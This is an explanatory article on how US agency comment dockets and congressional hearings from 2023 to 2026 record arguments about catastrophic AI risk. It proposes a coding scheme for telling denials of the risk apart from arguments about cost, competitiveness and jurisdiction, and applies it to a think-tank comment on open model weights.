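# Public comments and congressional testimony as a record of arguments about AI risk

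## How comments and testimony enter the public record

Two of the main ways people and organisations outside the US government put policy arguments on the record are filing written comments with federal agencies and testifying before committees of Congress. Since 2023, agencies and committees have gathered thousands of comments and many hours of testimony on artificial intelligence. Some of it concerns catastrophic risk, which is the possibility that AI causes mass death, loss of human control or harm of similar scale, through misuse or the system's own behaviour.

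The question is how often the people who submitted comments or testified disputed AI risk, and how often they argued only about other things, such as what a rule would cost, whether it would help China, or whether the states or the federal government should write it. Some readers of the debate over AI risk find many arguments for the danger and few careful rebuttals. They want to know whether critics made those rebuttals when policy was at stake, because a good one would have mattered most there. No published study seems to have counted this, so an answer has to come from partial measurements and from reading specific documents.

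Anyone using the public record has to allow for how it is made. Comments and testimony are filtered evidence, meaning that someone with an interest has chosen what reaches the reader. For example, a trade association decides which of its arguments to file, and a committee decides whom to invite.

On 30 October 2023, President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on the "safe, secure, and trustworthy" development of AI. In it he told the Commerce Department, among other things, to consult the public about powerful models with open weights. Weights are a trained model's numerical parameters, and when they are open, anyone can download and run the model. Federal policy changed direction when President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025. Three days later he signed Executive Order 14179, in which he directed his advisers to write an AI Action Plan. The National Science Foundation's *Request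 for Information on the Development of an Artificial Intelligence Action Plan* (2025), which opened the consultation on the plan, describes Biden's order as having "hampered the private sector's ability to innovate". Commenters in 2025 therefore already knew the administration's view of AI regulation when they began writing.

### Requests for information

Most of the AI comments covered here answer a request for information (RFI), a notice in which an agency asks the public questions without proposing a binding rule. Some agencies call it a request for comment. The agency collects the answers in a public file called a docket.

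The 2023 inquiry into AI accountability is a simple case. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), the Commerce Department agency that advises the president on telecommunications and information policy, opened it on 13 April 2023 with 34 questions, according to NTIA's *Artificial Intelligence Accountability Policy* (2024). In the notice, NTIA (2023) set a deadline of 12 June and said it wanted to know how outsiders could get reliable evidence that AI systems are "legal, effective, ethical, safe, and otherwise trustworthy". NTIA drew a comparison with financial audits, which give investors a reason to trust a company's accounts, and asked which policies would help AI audits, assessments and certifications do the same for AI systems. In June, NTIA (2023) announced that it had received roughly 1,447 comments, which anyone can read on Regulations.gov, the federal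 comment portal. It published its report on 27 March 2024.

Commenters could answer those questions without taking a view on catastrophe, so if a comment in that docket never mentions it, we learn almost nothing about what the commenter believed.

NTIA's questions the following year came much closer to the subject. It published NTIA's *Dual Use Foundation Artificial Intelligence Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024) in the Federal Register, the government's daily journal of rules and notices, on 26 February 2024. The public had 30 days to answer nine numbered questions, seven of them with several parts. Under question 2 NTIA asked what risks, "if any", come with widely available weights. It went on to ask how those risks compare with the risks of closed models and of other software and information resources, and which of them are the most severe and which the most likely. Someone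 who thought the danger of a catastrophe was negligible had an obvious place to write that down. (They didn't have to use it. Commenters could skip any question, and could raise matters that NTIA had not asked about.)

The inquiry's premise, however, leaned toward treating these models as risky. Biden's order defined a dual-use foundation model partly as one that showed, or could easily be made to show, high performance at tasks that "pose a serious risk" to security, the economy or public health. A commenter who doubted that any such model existed had to dispute the definition before answering the questions.

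Commenters only had to fill in a form on Regulations.gov and attach a document. NTIA warned that it would generally post everything without change, including any personal details that commenters volunteered, and asked them to leave out confidential material. A company whose best case for the safety of its models rested on confidential test results therefore could not make that case in full in a public comment. NTIA (2024) counted 332 comments.

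The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) ran the Action Plan consultation differently. Its notice, published on 6 February 2025 with a deadline of 15 March, had no numbered questions. OSTP asked for "priority actions" to sustain American dominance in AI and to keep burdensome requirements off private companies, and it listed twenty topics that a response might address, the tenth of which was "risks". Each person or institution could send one response of up to 15 pages, by email or post, to NITRD, the office that coordinates federal computing research. Fifteen pages is enough for a list of requests, but tight if the response also makes a technical argument that AI cannot cause a catastrophe.

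NITRD then removed submissions it considered duplicative or non-responsive, tried to remove proprietary, copyrighted and sensitive personal material, and posted 10,068 responses. It does not explain whether "duplicative" means the same person writing twice or many people sending the same text. The difference affects any estimate of the share of responses that make a given argument, because a form letter sent by five hundred people could appear as five hundred responses or as one.

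Totals also depend on the date of the count. On 21 March 2025 the law firm Mintz (2025) reported 8,755 comments. The government had not yet released any of them, so early accounts of their contents relied on those that commenters had published themselves. The White House later announced the release of over 10,000. NITRD's final figure is 1,313 higher than the March one, even after the removals.

OSTP issued two more requests that year. In the spring it asked how to rewrite the national plan for AI research, and the answers are on NITRD's page *Comments received in Response To Request for Information*. In the autumn, OSTP's *Notice of Request for Information; Regulatory Reform on Artificial Intelligence* (2025) asked the public to identify existing federal statutes and regulations that might need reform. It asked which changes were "necessary to promote AI innovation and adoption", with answers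 due by 27 October. Anyone who answered that question as written would write about the burden of rules, so a large number of cost arguments in that docket would be unsurprising and would be little guide to how commenters rated the risk.

### What changes when an agency proposes a rule

Much stricter law governs proposed rules. The Congressional Research Service's *An Overview of Federal Regulations and the Rulemaking Process* (2026), a guide by Congress's nonpartisan research staff, describes the steps. Under the Administrative Procedure Act, an agency generally has to publish the proposal and its legal authority for it, take comments, typically for at least 30 days, and review them. When it publishes the final rule, it must include a statement of the rule's basis and purpose and its responses to the comments. Exceptions include guidance documents, military and foreign affairs, and cases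 where the full procedure would be impracticable or against the public interest.

The text of the Administrative Procedure Act requires agencies only to consider comments, but courts have also required them to respond. *The Duty to Respond to Rulemaking Comments* (Levin, 2025) traces how this duty developed. For decades, courts treated an unanswered objection as a sign that the agency had not reasoned properly, and could strike down a rule as arbitrary on that ground. In *Perez v. Mortgage Bankers Association* (2015), the Supreme Court went further and described responding as a procedural duty under the Act itself, writing that an agency "must consider and respond to significant comments".

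In a common formulation, a comment is significant if it is relevant and accepting its point would require the agency to change the rule. Agencies may ignore comments that are obscure, purely speculative, or buried in a long advocacy document. The line is hard to draw in practice. Levin describes two appeals courts that disagreed about the same comment, from a New York land conservancy, on a tax regulation. The Eleventh Circuit held that the Treasury had answered it too cursorily, while the Sixth Circuit held that it needed no answer because the conservancy had raised a general concern without engaging with the provision in question.

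A single objection can halt a federal regulation if the agency doesn't answer it adequately. In *Ohio v. EPA* (2024), the Supreme Court halted a federal air pollution plan because the Environmental Protection Agency had not given a reasoned reply to a complaint about cost-effectiveness. Justice Barrett, dissenting, pointed out that only one comment in a huge file had raised the complaint, and that it had done so ambiguously.

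None of this applies to an RFI. NTIA promised to use the 2024 comments in a report to the president, and OSTP promised to consider the 2025 responses, but neither had to reply to commenters, and neither request proposed a rule that a court could strike down. An opponent of a proposed rule has good reason to file every serious objection, including "the danger you are regulating does not exist", because an objection the agency fails to answer may win the lawsuit. An opponent answering an RFI can lead with whatever that administration is most likely to want to hear and leave out the rest without hurting a legal challenge. These incentives suggest that an RFI record would contain fewer direct denials that the danger exists than a rulemaking docket would, but they don't show what any particular commenter would have written.

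### Hearings

A witness must be invited by a committee to testify, and committee staff often interview candidates beforehand, according to the guide to arranging witnesses in the Congressional Research Service's *Senate Committee Hearings* (2026). Committees generally try to get a range of views, but they are free to invite people with "only particular points of view". The minority party on most Senate committees can insist on its own witnesses for at least one day of hearings. It seldom does so formally, and the two parties usually agree on the list instead. Committees can also issue subpoenas, mostly in investigations, but most people are glad to accept an invitation because they want the platform.

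So if no witness at a hearing disputes a catastrophic risk, one dull but live explanation is that the committee invited nobody who would.

The guide to witness testimony in the Congressional Research Service's *Senate Committee Hearings* (2026) describes the usual procedure. Senate witnesses generally submit a written statement at least a day before the hearing, and committees seldom limit its length. They summarize it aloud at the hearing, then answer senators' questions, which staff have often drafted. Several committees limit each senator's questioning time, in some cases to five minutes per witness in the first round. Senators can send further written questions after the hearing, which the witness answers in writing. Most committees rarely require an oath at hearings on legislation, but oaths are more common in investigations and confirmations.

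House practice is similar, with one additional rule that bears on motive. The Congressional Research Service's *House Committee Hearings* (2015) describes this "truth in testimony" rule, which requires witnesses from outside government to disclose recent federal grants and contracts. In the form the guide describes, the rule covers only federal money, so a witness would not have to disclose a stake in an AI company.

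Most of a hearing's official record can be written material. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I.* (2024) is the official record of a subcommittee hearing on 16 May 2023. The witnesses were Sam Altman of OpenAI, Christina Montgomery of IBM and Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University. The chair, Senator Richard Blumenthal, swore them in, as is the committee's custom. The spoken part of the hearing fills the first 56 of more than 1,480 pages. The rest consists of prepared statements, written questions from four senators with the replies, and ten letters, memoranda and reports from others who did not testify, including the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, and the model developer Stability AI. One of the reports takes up over 1,200 pages. Blumenthal submitted all ten documents, so even material from those who did not testify entered the record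 through the chair.

The printed volume came out in 2024. Senate committees must post a transcript or recording within 21 business days of an open hearing, and people who want text sooner rely on journalists. In *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, Leach (2026) studied all six hearings in the "Oversight of AI" series that began that day, with 21 witnesses and 15 hours of recordings. For three of the six, Leach links to a transcript from the news site Tech Policy Press instead of an official one, such as *US Senate Judiciary Hearing on Oversight of A.I.* (Miller, 2023). Leach sorted passages of about three lines by the beliefs that witnesses and senators shared, for example that AI is inevitable. This is the nearest thing to a systematic reading of these hearings, but it does not count who disputed the risk.

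### Meetings that leave no transcript

Some of the most relevant discussion happened in private. In the autumn of 2023, Senate majority leader Chuck Schumer and three colleagues held nine "AI Insight Forums", which Schumer presented as better suited than ordinary hearings to such a complex subject. VentureBeat reported that the first would be closed to the press and public. According to Axios (2023), more than 60 senators attended its morning session on 13 September. Schumer told reporters outside that the participants had talked to each other "unvarnished", according to the Senate Democrats' transcript, *Majority Leader Schumer Delivers Remarks*.

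The eighth forum, on 6 December, was about doomsday scenarios. Miller (2023), in *US Senate AI 'Insight Forum' Tracker*, reconstructed it from interviews with attendees. Schumer opened by asking all seventeen participants to give their "p(doom)", the probability they assigned to an AI catastrophe, in thirty seconds or less. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley who had called for a pause in AI development, said afterwards that a number of people answered zero, and that they were almost exactly the people with a financial interest in the matter. Hodan Omaar of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank, gave no number. She likened the risk to other hypothetical and unproven ones, such as the chance that physicists create a black hole with a particle accelerator.

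An answer of zero is a very blunt denial, but the public has it only second-hand, from an opponent who gave no names or reasons. Thirty seconds left little time for reasons. The surviving record in the participants' own words is *Statements From The Eighth Bipartisan Senate Forum On Artificial Intelligence*, a page from Senator Chuck Schumer's office that lists written statements from fifteen of the seventeen participants.

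Committees can also close a formal hearing. The Senate's posting requirement does not apply to closed hearings. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Hearings in the House of Representatives*, a House committee may vote to close a hearing for a reason in the House rules, though the vast majority of House hearings are open. Agencies also consult people privately. Levin cites the legal scholar Jonathan Weinberg, who argues that writing a rule takes numerous consultations that the general public cannot join, and that officials listen most closely to industry and other experienced participants even during the comment period.

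### The main sources, 2023 to 2026

Congress's questions to witnesses shifted along with the executive orders. Crowell & Moring's *The Future is Here* (2023), a law firm's account of the second "Oversight of AI" hearing, stressed how united the two parties were on regulating AI. By 2025, the Senate Commerce Committee was holding a hearing on "winning the AI race", which IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, described as springtime for AI innovation. Turner Lee (2025), of the Brookings Institution, spoke to a House subcommittee about the future of AI in general. Feith's *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on Banking, Housing, and Urban Affairs* (2026), given at a hearing with "American Dominance" in its title, focused on competition with China and on export controls.

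| Date | Body | Question or title | Items |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13 April to 12 June 2023 | NTIA | How to support audits and other checks on AI systems | roughly 1,447 comments |
| 16 May 2023 | Senate Judiciary subcommittee | Rules for Artificial Intelligence | 3 witnesses |
| 25 July 2023 | Senate Judiciary subcommittee | Principles for Regulation | 3 witnesses |
| 12 September 2023 | Senate Judiciary subcommittee | Legislating on Artificial Intelligence | 3 witnesses |
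| 13 September to 6 December 2023 | Senate AI Insight Forums | Nine themes, including doomsday scenarios | 9 closed meetings |
| 2024 | Senate Judiciary subcommittee | Journalism; election deepfakes; insiders' perspectives | 3 hearings, 12 witnesses |
| 26 February 2024, for 30 days | NTIA | Risks and benefits of open weights | 332 comments |
| 6 February to 15 March 2025 | OSTP | Priority actions for the AI Action Plan | 10,068 responses |
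| 29 April to 29 May 2025 | OSTP | How to rewrite the national AI research plan | responses on NITRD's site |
| May 2025 | Senate Commerce Committee | Winning the AI race | 1 hearing |
| June 2025 | House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party | Algorithms and Authoritarians: Why U.S. AI Must Lead | 1 hearing |
| 17 September 2025 | House Oversight subcommittee | Shaping Tomorrow: The Future of Artificial Intelligence | 1 hearing |
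| 26 September to 27 October 2025 | OSTP | Which federal rules to reform for the sake of AI | docket OSTP-TECH-2025-0067 |
| 11 June 2026 | Senate Banking Committee | AI and the American Dream | 1 hearing |

The items in the last column vary in length and kind. A response to the Action Plan notice could be one line from a private citizen or fifteen pages from a company's lawyers, and either counts once among the 10,068. Altman's prepared statement, morning of spoken answers and written replies to four senators also count as one item. Anyone reporting what share of the record disputes the risk has to decide first whether to count documents, people or passages.

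## How to tell a denial of the risk from an argument about cost, competitiveness or jurisdiction

Counting denials requires a coding scheme, a list of categories with rules clear enough that two people would mostly label the same comment the same way. No published scheme seems to exist for arguments about AI risk in public comments, but researchers have built them for climate change and tobacco, and much of that work applies to AI risk too.

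Coan, Boussalis and colleagues (2021), in *Computer-assisted classification of contrarian claims about climate change*, sorted claims into five groups: warming is not happening, humans are not causing it, its effects are not bad, the solutions won't work, and climate science or its advocates are unreliable. Saying the effects won't be bad denies the danger, but someone who says the solutions won't work may accept the danger in full. Coan, Malla and colleagues (2026), in *Large language model reveals an increase in climate contrarian speech*, applied a revised version of this classification to speeches in Congress from 1994 to 2024. Complaints about the cost of climate measures made up about a third of all contrarian claims. Attacks on the science were much rarer, but they never fell sharply, and members of Congress mostly added arguments against the remedies rather than replacing the attacks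 with them.

A single category for "opposes regulation" would have hidden all of that. Scholars disagree about where denial ends. *Foundations of climate change denial* lists "policy denial" next to denial of the warming trend, its causes and its impact. Lamb et al. (2020) distinguish denial from arguments for delay, such as those that stress the downsides of climate policy. This distinction suits the question better, because a paragraph on compliance costs, however sound, does not rebut the case for AI catastrophe.

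The tobacco research helps with the categories other than denial. *The Policy Dystopia Model* (Ulucanlar, Fooks and Gilmore, 2016) analysed 65 papers on the industry's political activity and separated several arguments that are easy to confuse: that a policy will lead to job losses, that a public body is acting beyond its jurisdiction, that the evidence isn't good enough, and that the policy won't work.

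### The labels

A coder can give the same paragraph several of these labels, or none. Silence is the exception, since it describes a whole document.

| Label | When it applies | Borderline rule |
|---|---|---|
| Direct dispute | The writer gives a reason to think catastrophic risk is absent, impossible or very small | If the writer could add "but it may well happen" without contradiction, use another label |
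| Evidence objection | The writer calls the risk too speculative or unproven to act on | Add direct dispute only if the paragraph also gives a reason to think the risk is small |
| Marginal risk | The writer compares a model's risk with what existing tools, information or closed models already allow | Add direct dispute only if the comparison is with a world without AI and the writer argues that AI adds almost nothing to catastrophic risk |
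| Cost | A rule would burden developers, start-ups, research or users too heavily | Praise for a technology counts only if the writer warns that a rule would take the benefit away |
| Competitiveness | A rule would make the United States fall behind a rival | Harm to US firms with no rival in view is a cost argument |
| Jurisdiction | The writer argues about who may or should regulate | An agency that appears only as an example doesn't count |
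| Futility | A rule would fail to stop the technology or the people who misuse it | If the complaint is that a rival would take the lead, use competitiveness |
| Priority of present harms | Harms happening now deserve attention ahead of catastrophe | A list of present harms with no ranking doesn't count |
| Affirmation | The writer treats catastrophic risk as real enough to act on | "AI has risks" is too vague to count |
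| Silence | No paragraph in the document addresses catastrophic risk | Record whether the notice or the questioner asked about it |
| Other | Any other argument about policy, such as that a different remedy would work better | Add direct dispute if the writer says that the remedy makes the risk very small |

The test for direct disputes adapts one that *Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2025) applied to interviews from the Lex Fridman podcast. The paper counted two conclusions as contradictory only if the same speaker could not hold both.

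Most of the other rules for borderline cases come from real filings. TechNet (2025), a trade association for technology companies, asked for federal law to displace state law (pre-emption), arguing that a single federal approach would ease the burden of complying with varying state rules. That sentence makes both a jurisdiction argument and a cost argument, so a coder who had to pick one would be guessing.

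Chilson and Whitehair (2024), in *Public Interest Comment on the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA)*, written for the Abundance Institute, reject the idea that open models are inherently riskier than closed ones. They say that decades of experience with open source software contradict it. This can look like a denial of the risk, but open and closed models could be equally safe or equally dangerous and the point would still stand. It gets the marginal risk label. Stanford HAI (2024), a university AI institute, defined marginal risk against two baselines, closed models and older technologies such as search engines, and only the older technologies offer a route to saying that AI itself adds no danger. Chilson and Whitehair also argue that model weights are speech, so the First Amendment limits what any government may do about their publication. That counts as jurisdiction,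 since the label covers who *may* regulate as well as who should. (A narrower definition would need a separate label for constitutional objections.)

A text that mentions China isn't necessarily making a competitiveness argument. Beall (2025), testifying to a House committee, described one race with China for commercial dominance and another toward superintelligence that pits humanity "against time and our own creation". A keyword search for "China" might classify his testimony as opposing regulation. A human coder would label the second part an affirmation of the risk, and would add a competitiveness label only if he also said that a rule would make the United States fall behind.

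*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) uses the name "Distraction Argument" for the claim that talk of future catastrophe draws attention and resources away from the harms of current systems. Someone can believe this and still think the catastrophe is likely. A comment that only lists present harms does not make this argument. For example, Public Citizen (2025), a consumer advocacy group, listed harms that AI has already caused, including chatbots that gave minors self-harm and suicide prompts, but did not rank them against future risks.

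Swoboda and colleagues also found writers on both sides using "catastrophic", "extreme" and "existential" interchangeably. Commenters are no more careful, so a coder needs a default way to read vague phrases. The simplest is to interpret a phrase such as "significant risk" according to the question the commenter is answering. For instance, in its *NTIA Comment on Foundation Models With Open Weights* (2024), the Center for AI Policy asks the government to keep the weights of "high-risk" models from becoming widely available. Because the docket is about models that pose a serious risk to security, a coder would count this as affirming that risk.

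### Which premise a dispute attacks

Direct disputes attack different parts of the case for danger. Yampolskiy (2021), in *AI Risk Skepticism*, lists more than thirty objections. He argues that AI risk is serious and compares sceptics with people who deny climate change. Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy (2023), in a longer survey also titled *AI Risk Skepticism*, sort the objections by the "type of mistaken thinking" involved. Neither list is neutral, but both are useful for naming the objections. Most of the objections that dispute the danger attack one of four premises.

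- **Capability will not arrive.** Yampolskiy's examples include "superintelligence is impossible" and the claim that no obvious path leads there from current AI. Koçak and colleagues found ten podcast guests arguing that there is no credible near-term path. Where the worry is misuse, the equivalent claim is that models can't give a would-be attacker much help.
- **Systems will not seek power.** On this view, a drive for self-preservation or control doesn't just appear, and somebody would have to program it in. The podcast version is that people design AI, whereas evolution shaped animals, so AI lacks the drives that would make it dangerous.
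- **Humans will keep control.** "We can always just turn it off" belongs here. So does the argument that capability will grow gradually enough for safety measures to keep up.
- **Defences will suffice.** The AI researcher Yann LeCun told Fridman that personal AI assistants will block manipulative AI much as a spam filter blocks junk mail, and that countermeasures have followed every technological breakthrough.

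A good argument against one premise can leave much of the risk in place. Even if AI systems never seek power, for example, a terrorist can still misuse one. The coder should therefore also note whether the writer disputes misuse, the system's own behaviour or both.

Yampolskiy quotes a rougher division by Stuart Russell, who hears three kinds of objection when he presents AI risk to technical audiences: denial, deflection (the problem is real but we shouldn't try to solve it) and the instant solution ("can't we just do ABC?"). Instant solutions are hard to classify. A speaker who says "keep it in a box" disputes the risk if they mean that the box will hold. If they only mean that boxes are a better policy than licences, the argument goes under "other".

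### Paragraphs, documents and unstated premises

Earlier researchers chose different units. Leach coded the Senate hearings by statement to find themes. Coan and colleagues (2026) coded paragraphs and allowed several labels for each, after finding that more than one claim per paragraph was "the rule, not the exception". One sentence about natural gas contained four claims: that fossil fuels are plentiful, that the country needs them, that they bring growth, and that climate policy kills jobs. Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026), in *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, gathered 2,664 comments from 40 federal AI dockets and counted the citations in them. They note that the varied formatting of PDF comments makes individual claims difficult to code.

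The paragraph is a reasonable compromise as the unit of coding for written comments, because commenters have already divided the text and a second coder will find the same breaks. For hearings, the equivalent is a witness's answer to one question.

Once the paragraphs are coded, an analyst should report both how many paragraphs dispute the risk and how many documents contain at least one such paragraph. In the document count, a fifteen-page response with a single dismissive argument counts the same as one that argues the point throughout. The paragraph count gives the most weight to whoever writes the most.

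*Corporate political activity in the context of unhealthy food advertising restrictions*, a study of a consultation on food advertising across London's transport network, coded both whole responses and the arguments within them. It first recorded who had sent each response and whether they supported or opposed the restrictions, then coded the arguments of the food and advertising companies that were opposed. Recording each document's position first is worth copying, but coding only opposed companies' arguments would miss some people who want AI regulation and also think the talk of extinction is wrong, especially those most worried about current harms.

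Coders should also stick to what the writer put on the page, even though they will miss part of the argument because people leave a lot out. In the podcast interviews, 76% of the conclusions rested on at least one premise that the speaker never stated. Koçak and colleagues used language models to fill in the missing steps, which makes sense for mapping a debate. In a count of who disputed the risk, filling them in could lead the coder to add a denial that the writer never made. Guessing at motives causes similar trouble. *Intent in climate delay discourses* (Lamb and Mattila, 2025) points out that the same argument for delay can come from an interest group trying to stall or from citizens with a legitimate worry.

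### How far the argument goes

People can deny the risk by answering "zero" or by rebutting a published argument in detail, but only the rebuttal gives readers something to check. A three-level depth scale records this difference.

1. **Assertion.** The writer says the risk is nil or tiny and gives no reason. This falls short of a direct dispute, so the coder records it separately as a bare denial. The zeros that participants reportedly gave at Senator Schumer's forum would go here.
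2. **Reason.** The writer attacks one of the four premises and says why it is false.
3. **Engagement.** The writer picks out a particular argument for the danger, by author, title or a recognisable chain of steps, and says where it fails.

The lowest level, a bare denial, can be hard to identify. In *AI Has Opportunity to Improve Lives*, Senator Ted Cruz made an argument about cost. He complained of "fearmongering" and called several regulatory proposals onerous, especially for start-ups. He granted that AI carries some risks, but said he had "a hard time viewing them as existential". That remark is at most a bare denial, since he gave no reason to think that AI won't escape human control. It may not even be a denial, because the risks he had just listed were misinformation, discrimination and security, and many people who fear an AI catastrophe would agree that misinformation and discrimination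 are not existential.

Citations should be recorded in their own column, not used to measure depth. A company can cite ten sources on the economic value of AI and none on its dangers, and someone can explain why a system won't seek power without citing anybody. Counting citations would also tend to give businesses lower scores. Tran and colleagues found that, at equal length, comments from governments, civil society groups, trade associations and universities contained 1.7 to 2.4 times as many citations as those from businesses. The researchers suggest that some commenters rely more on assertion or on their own authority.

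### A worked example

Daniel Castro, director of the Center for Data Innovation, signed its comment to NTIA (2024) in the docket on open weights. The Center is part of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF). The comment is a good test case because Castro opposes restrictions and answers six of the nine questions, including the one on risk. It has 18 paragraphs after a cover letter that summarizes them.

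| Question | Paragraphs | Castro's argument | Labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Definitions | 4 | What "open" and "widely available" should mean | none |
| 2. Risks | 1 | No standard benchmark identifies dangerous models, and bomb-making advice is already online | evidence objection, marginal risk |
| 2. Risks | 1 | NTIA should look at how much risk open models add | marginal risk |
| 2. Risks | 1 | Government answered getaway cars with better policing, not a ban on cars | other |
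| 3. Benefits | 3 | Open models help research, safety work and learning | none |
| 3. Benefits | 1 | Competition helps users, so policy should neither penalize nor favour open models | other |
| 3. Benefits | 1 | If the US restricts open models, China and others will fill the gap | competitiveness |
| 5. Managing risks | 1 | Export limits on encryption in the 1990s did not stop bad actors and hurt US users and firms | futility, cost |
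| 5. Managing risks | 1 | Specific countermeasures beat restrictions, which would harm good uses and can't stop releases abroad | futility, cost, other |
| 5. Managing risks | 1 | The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) should study models that repeat their training data | none |
| 7. Regulation | 1 | Limits on sharing weights across borders would raise costs and shut US firms out of markets | cost |
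| 7. Regulation | 1 | Rules should cover uses, because rules on development could make open source impractical | cost, other |
| 8. Future decisions | 1 | No evidence supports special treatment above a computing threshold, and sudden new abilities are less likely than people thought | evidence objection |

Eight of the comment's eighteen paragraphs get no label. In the other ten, cost appears four times; evidence objections, marginal risk and futility appear twice each; and competitiveness appears once. By these rules, the comment contains no direct dispute of the risk and no affirmation of it. Castro never mentions extinction, mass death or loss of human control.

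If evidence objections counted as disputes, two of the 18 paragraphs, or two of the ten with labels, would count as disputing the risk. The whole document would move from "does not dispute" to "disputes" because of one sentence about benchmarks and another about computing thresholds. If many opponents of regulation write the way Castro does, the decision about how to classify evidence objections could determine the headline figure for an entire docket.

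Castro comes closest to disputing the risk in his last paragraph. He cites *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, a 2023 paper by Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo, as evidence that models are less likely to gain abilities suddenly than people had thought, and adds that better evaluation can help to assess what models can do. The point about sudden gains bears on the case for danger, since an ability that appears without warning could do harm before anyone has tested for it. A coder could fairly call it a sourced attack on the premise that humans will lose control. But "less likely than people thought" is a much weaker claim than "very unlikely", and Castro could have added, without contradicting himself, that a catastrophe may well happen. A coder who still counted the passage as a direct dispute would find one in 18 paragraphs.

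Two other passages are hard to classify. Castro writes that there are "almost always better ways to mitigate these risks" than restricting models. This resembles the claim that defences will suffice, but he is comparing remedies and doesn't say how much danger would remain after the better one. He also says the Department of Transportation should write rules for self-driving cars, which might count as an argument about jurisdiction if it were more than an example of regulating uses of AI.

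Coding from summaries would give yet another result. The Center for Data Innovation's web page for the comment describes restrictions as ineffective and bad for innovation, competition and US competitiveness, which a coder would record as arguments about futility, cost and competitiveness. The page omits the comment's objections about evidence, so deciding whether to count them would make no difference.

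ITIF had discussed catastrophe less than four months earlier, in its *Statement to the US Senate AI Insight Forum* (2023). In it, Omaar began with an article by the investor Ian Hogarth on "God-like AI", defined existential harm as the annihilation of humanity or a permanent and drastic loss of its potential, and set out three broad ways it might hypothetically come about. The forum was about doomsday scenarios, so the statement addressed a different question from NTIA's, which was about open weights.

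### What "speculative" means

The hardest boundary to draw is between an evidence objection and a direct dispute, and the word "speculative" causes the most trouble. In a filing to OSTP, the Alliance for the Future, an advocacy group, urged NIST to work on "practical, innovation-friendly guardrails" instead of speculative or overly restrictive ones. Calling guardrails speculative could mean that the dangers aren't real, or that nobody has shown yet that they are.

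There is a decent case for reading "speculative" as a denial of the risk. People often call a fear speculative because they don't expect it to come true. Swoboda and colleagues quote an interview in which the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell called the claim that AI could destroy humanity "very unlikely and speculative", as though the two went together. The policy advice also suggests a denial, because thin evidence would be a strange reason for doing nothing if a commenter believed there was a one in ten chance of mass death. And the tobacco researchers list "there is not (good) enough evidence" among the arguments the industry uses to deny a policy's benefits.

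"Speculative" can also be meant literally, as a remark about evidence. A person can think that nobody knows how likely a catastrophe is, and that anyone who wants a law has to show more than a story about how one could happen. *Views on AI aren't binary — they're plural* (Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas, 2024) reports both the complaint that people assign probabilities to catastrophe without evidence and the belief that out-of-control AI has a negligible probability. It lists them separately, and someone could hold the first without the second. Lawyers may also be borrowing the word from rulemaking, where a speculative comment is an unsupported one. The argument from policy advice is also weaker if the commenter expects the rule itself to do great damage, because someone who takes a risk seriously can still reasonably want strong evidence before accepting that damage.

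The literal reading is the better default. A writer who only calls a risk "speculative" hasn't said whether they doubt the capability, the motive, the loss of control or the weakness of the defences, so nobody can check or answer the claim. This default will count some people who think the risk is negligible under evidence objections, so an analyst should publish the totals with and without that category. Under this rule, the Alliance's sentence is an evidence objection. Mitchell's remark is a direct dispute because she went on to give a reason, which was that she didn't believe a superintelligent system would fail to care about human values.

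## The 2024 inquiry on open model weights

Castro's comment was one of a few hundred that NTIA received in early 2024, when it asked what the government should do about powerful AI models with open weights. NTIA asked directly about risk, but the opponents of restrictions it later quoted mostly argued that open models add little to the risk that closed models and older technologies already pose, which can be true even if a catastrophe is likely.

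### What NTIA asked

NTIA asked the public nine main questions and 43 sub-questions. In Question 2, on risk, it first asked how the risks of making weights widely available "compare to the risks associated with non-public model weights." It asked for two more comparisons in the part about new security threats.

The wording of question 2 suited the task, because President Biden had asked for advice about open weights in particular, and a danger that open and closed models share equally is no reason to restrict only the open ones. But commenters could answer the question without estimating how likely a catastrophe was. Even the part about the most severe and most likely risks required only a ranking.

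NTIA also left out examples that would have drawn commenters' attention to catastrophic risks. Biden's order lists three abilities that could make a model dangerous: helping non-experts make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, enabling powerful cyberattacks, and evading human control through deception. NTIA's notice quoted the order's definition but stopped just before that list, and none of its 52 questions mentions these weapons or loss of human control. The notice did ask about threats to public health and defence, so commenters who ignored misuse skipped a topic NTIA had raised, while those who ignored loss of human control did not.

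### Who answered

In *Talking to a Brick Wall* (2025), Susan Ariel Aaronson, who studies data and AI governance at George Washington University, examined how NTIA ran this consultation. She listed everyone who had responded and grouped them by how they described themselves. After removing duplicates, she had 326 comments.

| Type of respondent | Comments | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Individuals | 241 | 74% |
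| Firms | 30 | 9% |
| Think tanks and university or other research groups | 25 | 8% |
| Non-profits and charities | 17 | 5% |
| Business or trade associations | 9 | 3% |
| Other | 4 | 1% |

Eighty-one individuals commented anonymously. They made up a third of the individuals and a quarter of all commenters, and some gave only initials, a first name or a profession. Many commenters answered just one or two of the questions, and a few sent tweets or artwork.

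Aaronson writes that most respondents supported open-source systems, though many supporters also described risks. She gives no figure for this because she focused more on the process than on what people argued. Her paper is therefore good evidence about who wrote in, weaker evidence about how many favoured openness, and no evidence about how many disputed the risk of a catastrophe.

The commenters were not typical of the public. Aaronson found that most who gave their names had a direct stake in the outcome. She contrasts the docket with a 2023 YouGov poll of 1,128 people, published by the Artificial Intelligence Policy Institute, in which 23% supported "open sourcing powerful AI models", 47% opposed it and 30% didn't know. The question began with a summary of each side's case, including the worry that bad actors could use the models to build biological weapons, and a different summary might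 have changed the results. Still, the gap between the poll and the docket is wide, probably because people who build with open models had more reason to write to NTIA than people who were vaguely uneasy about them.

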